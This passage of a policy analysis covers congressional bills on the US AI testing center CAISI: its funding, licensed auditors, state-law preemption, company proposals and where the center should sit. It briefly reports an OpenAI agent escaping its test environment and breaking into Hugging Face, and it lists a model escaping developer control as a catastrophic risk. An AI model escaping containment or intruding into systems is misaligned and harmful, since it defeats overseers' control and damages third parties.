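The bill's main weakness is its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. Two sources told Transformer that the obstacle was a House rule that currently caps what such a bill can authorize at $20 million. As a result, a bill meant to strengthen the center would authorize less than the president requested. Charlie Bullock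 of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 on technical experts hired under special pay rules, which allow salaries above the normal federal scale. The limit could make it harder for the center to compete with AI companies for staff. The committee accepted an amendment from Democratic Representative George Whitesides directing the center to follow trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. That would restore some of the attention to autonomy that CAISI's published tests have lacked.

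The committee approved several related bills on the same day. One would direct NIST, in consultation with CISA, to set up a voluntary program and a national database for reporting flaws in AI systems. This could be useful, but a company that found a flaw might have to choose among NIST's program, the Treasury's clearinghouse and the Super Intelligence Force's warning system. The committee did not explain in its summary how the three would work together.

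### Licensed auditors in the Great American AI Act

Obernolte's more ambitious proposal, with Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, would turn the center into something closer to a regulator. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) applies its strictest rules to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. Private auditors would do most of the checking:

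1. CAISI licenses auditing organizations that can show they are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each large developer hires one within a year of the law's passage and again every six months.
3. The auditor examines the developer's records, systems and staff, and judges whether its precautions against catastrophe are adequate.
4. The auditor reports to CAISI, and the developer has 30 days to say what it will do about the findings.
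5. If new evidence undermines an earlier finding, the auditor must tell CAISI within seven days.
6. CAISI can order extra audits, take away an auditor's license or refer a case to the attorney general.

The draft would fix some of the problems with the voluntary accord that six companies made at the White House in September. Under the accord, each company chooses an auditor, with no common rules on auditors' independence. The draft would have CAISI set those rules. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the transparency rules. As Transformer points out, they would not have to follow their auditors' advice.

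The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, including help with weapons and a model's escape from its developer's control. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk, given the probability and size of each. Auditors would therefore have to estimate probabilities, which federal agencies failed to do for infrastructure in 2024. The test is also odd in principle, because a model that might cure several diseases could pass with a substantial chance of killing thousands of people, even if a cheap precaution would remove most of the danger.

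The center could charge fees to auditors and large developers, which would make it less dependent on Congress. But its legal basis would last only three years, and the first audits might come a year after passage. Congress would therefore have only a few rounds of results when it decided whether to renew the system.

The draft also contains a program for agencies to coordinate on testbeds, which are facilities for testing AI systems under controlled conditions. It would help if CAISI could use an Energy Department supercomputer without negotiating access each time.

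The Institute for Law & AI counts 45 sections in the draft, on subjects ranging from catastrophic risk to lessons for schoolchildren. The most contentious part would override many state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer reports that the override was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

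Obernolte and Trahan have therefore tried to pass the larger draft in pieces. On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsored. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as drawn from that draft. It keeps the audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. It would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), so it may meet the same objection.

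### The Senate bill and Lieu's bill

The main Senate proposal for the center is S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from two Republicans and two Democrats. It would keep CAISI in NIST and limit it to voluntary standards and tests. MeriTalk reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of the bill by voice vote in 2024, so the idea has had support from both parties for some time.

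One of the bill's clauses would hinder joint work. If a company marked information it gave CAISI as confidential, only the company and CAISI could see it, and other agencies could receive only combined data that did not identify the source. Read literally, this would stop CAISI from showing a biologist at the National Institutes of Health a worrying answer from an unreleased model if the developer had marked it confidential. Companies need some assurance that their secrets won't spread through the government, but the bill could provide it by limiting sharing to named, cleared experts.

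The Senate bill also provides for agencies to coordinate on testbeds. NIST and the Energy Department would run one for finding and making new materials. That is useful capability research, but it would not help anyone judge whether a model is dangerous.

Representative Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) deals with coordination more broadly, with provisions on agencies' AI officers, the officers' council and how agencies work together on AI. These arrangements now rest largely on an OMB memorandum that the next administration could replace. The bill would also let CAISI coordinate federal research on the reliability, security and safety of AI. No single office clearly has that job now, and one that did would have a reason to count what agencies spend on the research.

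Lieu's bill authorizes the least funding, $10 million for a single year. It has the best protection against political interference, because it would let CAISI's staff and partners confidentially report breaches of scientific integrity rules. For example, an employee could report a superior who had softened a finding.

### What AI companies want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for a stronger federal role. On June 10, 2026, two days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the company called for mandatory independent testing and a legal power to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposed rules would start at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, and would cover only companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes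 that federal law override state rules only on the safety matters it covers, leaving states free to regulate subjects such as child safety.

OpenAI wants CAISI to be the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and for measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the duties in OpenAI's framework have to be carried out in sequence, and that the later ones depend on earlier steps the framework doesn't mention. Most of these proposals have the same problem. For example, auditors cannot check a company against a standard until someone has written it, and CAISI has too few staff to write many.

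Support from companies makes a law more likely to pass, but it is weak evidence that the law would be strict enough. A large developer can afford audits more easily than a new competitor can, and may prefer one federal rule to several state ones.

### What the elections changed

Congress did little with these bills before the November 2026 elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

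Even so, pressure to act was growing. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A House bill followed that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

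Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Semafor described only one proposal as viable before then, a draft by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. Its text was not public at the time. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, which the June 2026 executive order on hacking ability left out.

Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). They will probably want a narrower override of state laws than Obernolte and Trahan proposed. President Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a law on AI will need either his agreement or many Republican votes.

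Supporters have some Republicans to work with, since seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). A modest bill like the AI Security and Innovation Act seems most likely to pass, because every committee member who voted supported it and it gives CAISI no power over companies. Supporters could also raise CAISI's budget through a spending bill without settling the other arguments.

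### Where the center should sit

Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department altogether, two sources told Transformer. Their concern is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding dangers in a profitable American product. The options have different strengths:

| Home | Independence | Expertise | Access to secrets | Conflict of mission |
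|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Known for neutral technical work, but several levels below the president | Measurement, standards and the existing test staff | Relies on other agencies | Mild: it needs companies' goodwill |
| Elsewhere in Commerce | Closer to the secretary, so more exposed to politics | Existing staff could move together | Relies on other agencies for weapons data | Stronger: the department promotes business |
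| Energy | A cabinet department, with laboratories that have their own scientific culture | Nuclear science, biology and supercomputers | Very good | It builds AI for science through the Genesis Mission |
| Defense | Part of a military hierarchy | Hacking and weapons | Very good | It buys and uses the models it would judge |
| Independent agency | Potentially the greatest | Would have to recruit or transfer staff | Would have to build up clearances and trust | The least |

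The Department of Energy looks like the best alternative for tests that involve weapons, because it already has the classified information, the computers, and agreements with AI companies on supercomputing. But it is under pressure to show that AI can speed up science, and a center there might find it awkward to report that a model in the department's own flagship program was unsafe.

The Defense Department has the knowledge but would be a poor choice for civilian testing. In March 2026 it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. A developer that had refused the department's terms would hesitate to give it an unreleased model with the safeguards removed. Lawmakers have also mentioned the State Department, which has experience in diplomacy but little in testing software.

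An independent agency would have the clearest mission, but it would be small and new, with no cabinet secretary to argue for it. CAISI could also lose some of the staff who make it valuable if it moved. It has already had at least three heads in 2026.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study moving CAISI elsewhere within the Commerce Department. The study would not cover moving it to Energy, Defense or an independent agency. The Great American AI Act draft would have the secretary set up the center without requiring it to be in NIST. Congress could get a better answer on where to put CAISI by asking GAO to compare all the options, since GAO has no department's interests to protect.

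For now, keeping CAISI in NIST but guaranteeing it a seat in White House discussions and the right to publish would probably achieve more than moving it. Its main problem in 2026 was that officials could ignore its results or keep them private, and they could do that wherever it was located.

### The case against a larger or permanent body

One risk is that a testing center can become a regulator without Congress deciding that it should. If every large developer gives its models to CAISI and investors come to expect its approval, a voluntary test becomes a license in practice. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that excessive restrictions "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. The bills address this risk by denying CAISI enforcement powers and limiting how other regulators can use its information. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, unlike the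 others, adds licensed auditors and penalties.

An expiry date is a reasonable response to how quickly AI changes. A center designed around the models of 2026 may be testing for the wrong dangers by 2031, and a government program with a permanent budget is hard to close. But an expiry date also makes it harder to recruit. An engineer with a good offer from an AI company might not join a center that could close in three years. Congress could instead require a full review every few years and let the center continue unless Congress voted to close it.

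CAISI may also struggle to spend $84 million well right away, because it would have to hire about 150 technical people, most of them in demand elsewhere, while its leadership keeps changing. Building up over several years would be wiser, and the president's $27 million request would be a reasonable first step.

A bigger budget might not bring more influence either. Britain's institute has no direct regulatory powers, yet Transformer finds that it appears to have more influence in its government than CAISI does in Washington. This may be partly because the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. If the White House doesn't want technical advice, Congress could multiply CAISI's budget and improve its reports without getting those in power to read them.

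These arguments support growing the center gradually and reviewing it often more than they support leaving it as it is. The government is already making decisions about particular models, as it did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and it will keep making them whether or not it has good tests. At $84 million, a full version of CAISI would cost about 2% of what federal agencies spent on AI research in 2025.
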